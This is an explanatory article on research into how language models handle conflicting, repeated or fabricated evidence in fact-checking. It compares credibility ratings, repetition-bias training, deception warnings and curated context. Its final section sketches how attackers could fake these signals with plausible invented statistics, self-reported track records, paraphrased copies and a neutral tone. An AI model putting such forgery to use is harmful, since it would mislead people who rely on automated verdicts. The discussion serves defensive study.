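For news sites, published ratings are an obvious substitute for a full track record. In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained models to use information about sources' credibility as they write, which is called credibility-aware generation. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), Ge, Wu and colleagues tried adding such information without retraining the models that give the answers.

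The researchers built a dataset called CONFACT from 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had already judged. GPT-4 turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, and they collected the top ten Google results. For the claim that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron, a BBC page and one from Iran's Mehr News Agency took opposite sides. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 claims, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them.

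Most of the ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets for political bias and factual reliability. Ge and colleagues tried using them at three points. They could remove pages from low-rated outlets before ranking, add a description of the publisher to each passage in the prompt, or include credibility in the ranking itself:

score = relevance + β × credibility,

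where β sets how much credibility counts.

Accuracy is misleading here because the right answer is "No" for 236 of the 287 claims. A program that always answered "No" would be right 82.2% of the time, and no method in the study exceeded 82.9%. The table therefore shows macro-F1, which gives "Yes" and "No" equal weight. Its scores are for the system when it used only the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings.

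| Use of the ratings | LLaMA-3.1 | Qwen-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Remove pages from low-rated outlets | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Add credibility to the ranking | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Describe the publisher in the prompt | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| None, with step-by-step reasoning | 65.5 | 64.3 | 68.0 |
| Describe the publisher, with step-by-step reasoning | 66.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |

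Describing the publisher in the prompt helped every model, by 0.3 to 4.4 points. These gains are small, and with only 51 "Yes" claims, a few changed answers could produce most of them. The paper's text reports larger gains on all 611 claims, of ten points in F1 for LLaMA and five in accuracy for Mistral. But its detailed results show smaller gains when the prompts are otherwise alike. For direct answers, LLaMA's F1 rose from 66.1 to at most 69.3, and Mistral's accuracy from 77.6% to at most 80.0%.

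Adding credibility to the ranking made all three models worse. Ge and colleagues point out that a reputable outlet's page may contain little about the claim, so ranking it higher can displace better evidence. Removing low-rated pages also has a drawback, because a verifier sometimes needs to see a misleading claim in context to identify the error. Putting the rating in the prompt lets the model use information about both the publisher and the passage, which may be why it worked better.

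### Training a model to ignore copies

When a prompt repeated a claim from a weak source, models could prefer that claim to one from a government agency. Jakob Schuster and colleagues first told models to assess the sources and not to let simple repetition influence them. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. The researchers then trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, to give the same answer whether or not the prompt repeated a table.

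The method is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's output. Here the "teacher" is the original model and the "student" is a copy that the researchers adjust. The teacher sees two conflicting tables once each. The student sees the same prompt, and also a version in which one table appears twice. Training minimizes

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition),

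where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Both terms compare the student with the teacher's answer to the prompt without repetition.

Suppose the teacher gives a wildlife agency's 30 days a probability of 0.7 and the hotel's 50 days a probability of 0.3. The student agrees until the hotel's table appears twice, when its probabilities reverse. The first term is then zero, and the second is

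0.8 × [0.7 × log(0.7 / 0.3) + 0.3 × log(0.3 / 0.7)] = 0.27.

Training reduces this loss by moving the student's answer to the repeated version back towards 0.7.

The researchers trained on 1,500 pairs of tables attributed to newspapers and named people, then tested on different entities, with government agencies and social media users as sources. They also prompted the model to consider credibility, so the results in the table reflect both the training and the prompt. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over seven training runs.

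| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before | Effect of repetition, after | Preference for the agency, before | Preference for the agency, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency and no source | 45.9 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government agency and social media user | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

In the first comparison, repetition bias fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. In the second, repetition bias fell by almost as much and the preference for the agency nearly tripled. This is good evidence that training can reduce a model's repetition bias, even for types of source absent from its training.

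It is less clear whether the model learned to tell a copy from real corroboration. Training also reduced the difference between its responses to two users who each had a table and two users named on a single table. If the two users had checked the facts independently, their agreement should count for more, but the training may have taught the model to ignore it. The method also uses the original model's preferences as its target, whether or not they are sensible.

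Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing exact duplicates before they reached the prompt would have worked just as well in this experiment, but real websites usually reword what they copy. A useful next test would compare pages that paraphrase a single report with pages that describe separate observations, to see whether the trained model treats them differently.

### Warning the model about deception

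Fabricated evidence can be hard to refute when each statement in it sounds plausible. Herun Wan and colleagues propose analyzing its purpose instead, with a method they call Deceptive Intent Shielding. One model reads each piece of evidence and adds a description before it of how it may be meant to mislead. Another model then reads the evidence with these descriptions and rates how much it believes the claim.

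The table shows belief ratings from 1 to 5 for the subtly distorted claims, after three rewrites of the fabricated evidence.

| Model giving the rating | No evidence | Evidence, no warning | Warning by GPT-4.1 | Warning by GPT-5 | Warning by Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.37 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
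| Qwen-turbo, reasoning | 2.03 | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.36 | 3.45 |

GPT-4.1's warnings lowered these ratings by about 1.1 points on average, while the other two analysts' warnings lowered them by about half a point. GPT-4.1 had written the fabricated evidence, which may have made the tricks in it easier for that model to identify. A defender who doesn't know which model the attacker used should probably expect the smaller effect.

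All the evidence was fabricated, so these results don't show whether the defences let models keep believing genuine evidence. A warning placed in front of a genuine article might lower belief just as much. The analyst's task was to infer deceptive intent, so it could well find some in an honest article too.

When Herun Wan and colleagues checked whether GPT-5 could identify the evidence's intent, it classified about 99% of the fabricated pieces as directly or indirectly supporting their claim. But honest evidence also supports a claim, so this doesn't show that the model can recognize deception. The researchers could test whether it can by having the same analyst write warnings for a mix of genuine and fabricated articles, without telling it which were which.

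### Giving the model evidence that people have checked

Another approach is to choose the evidence before the model sees it. In their 2026 study *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, had already judged. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles as evidence improved their verdicts much more than extended reasoning or web search did.

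This agrees with the earlier result that Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate with evidence that annotators chose than with evidence that TF-IDF retrieved. It is good news for services that want to match new posts to existing fact-checks. But when an article is about the exact claim being checked, most of the verification is already done. The experiment shows that models can use good evidence when they have it, but not whether they would reject a bad article placed beside it.

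Curation also depends on somebody having investigated the subject. People check prominent politicians' claims, but probably not the incubation period of the Malaysian plover. For an obscure claim, the system would have to use ordinary search results, where it most needs help judging sources.

### Who decides which sources count as reliable?

Ratings and curated collections leave much of the decision to the organization that compiles them. In CONFACT, that is mainly Media Bias/Fact Check, and the CONFACT annotators often trusted outlets that it had flagged as unreliable. In a small follow-up, four language researchers judged 20 claims and were right 49.5% of the time without ratings and 50.3% with them, so expert ratings don't automatically settle a conflict for human readers either.

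A single rating for a whole outlet is also imprecise. A newspaper that covers politics well may be unreliable on plovers, and an ornithologist's personal site may have no rating at all. Rating outlets by subject would be better, but it would take far more work.

Ge and colleagues tried to fill the gaps by having a language model search for information about unrated publishers and write a description of each. This covered more publishers but did not clearly improve the verdicts. When LLaMA reasoned step by step, its F1 on the 287 claims fell from 66.1 with the human ratings alone to 61.2 with the generated descriptions added, though its direct answers improved slightly.

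Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but note that institutions often reproduce social inequalities, so a person from a marginalized group may sometimes be more credible than the official account. Training a model to keep a fixed preference for government agencies would make it harder to correct cases where the model wrongly favours the official account. An operator can reduce this risk by showing users which ratings a verdict relied on and who produced them, so that users can dispute the ratings as well as the verdict.

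### Could an attacker imitate the new signals?

Every defence that rewards a particular signal gives attackers a reason to fake it. The statistical checklist is meant to catch implausible figures and unsuitable methods, so invented data can pass if the numbers are believable and the method fits the study. The hotel could report an invented study of 60 nests, with an average incubation of 50 days and a 95% interval of 49.5 to 50.5. Those numbers are all possible, and an attacker could use a language model to check that they are. In the tests with the checklist, consistent statistics persuaded all five models more than impossible ones did, so a competent forger might even benefit from the checklist.

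A track record is harder to fake if the operator stores it separately from the documents. If the software copies the record from the page, the hotel can write that seven of its last eight bird reports proved correct. Ratings should also be stored separately, and the system should look them up by the page's web address, not by a name in the text. An attacker might still persuade a trusted site to publish the claim. Generated descriptions of publishers are easier to manipulate because they rely on web searches, and an attacker can publish flattering pages about a fake outlet.

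Training against repetition makes simple copying less useful, but an attacker can have a model write ten different versions and publish them under ten names. Detecting this requires knowing where each page got its facts. An attacker could also try to avoid warnings about deceptive intent by writing in a neutral tone and mentioning a few objections, although nobody has tested how well that works.

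Curated collections are probably the hardest of these to corrupt because people review what goes into them, though the protection depends on how good the review is.
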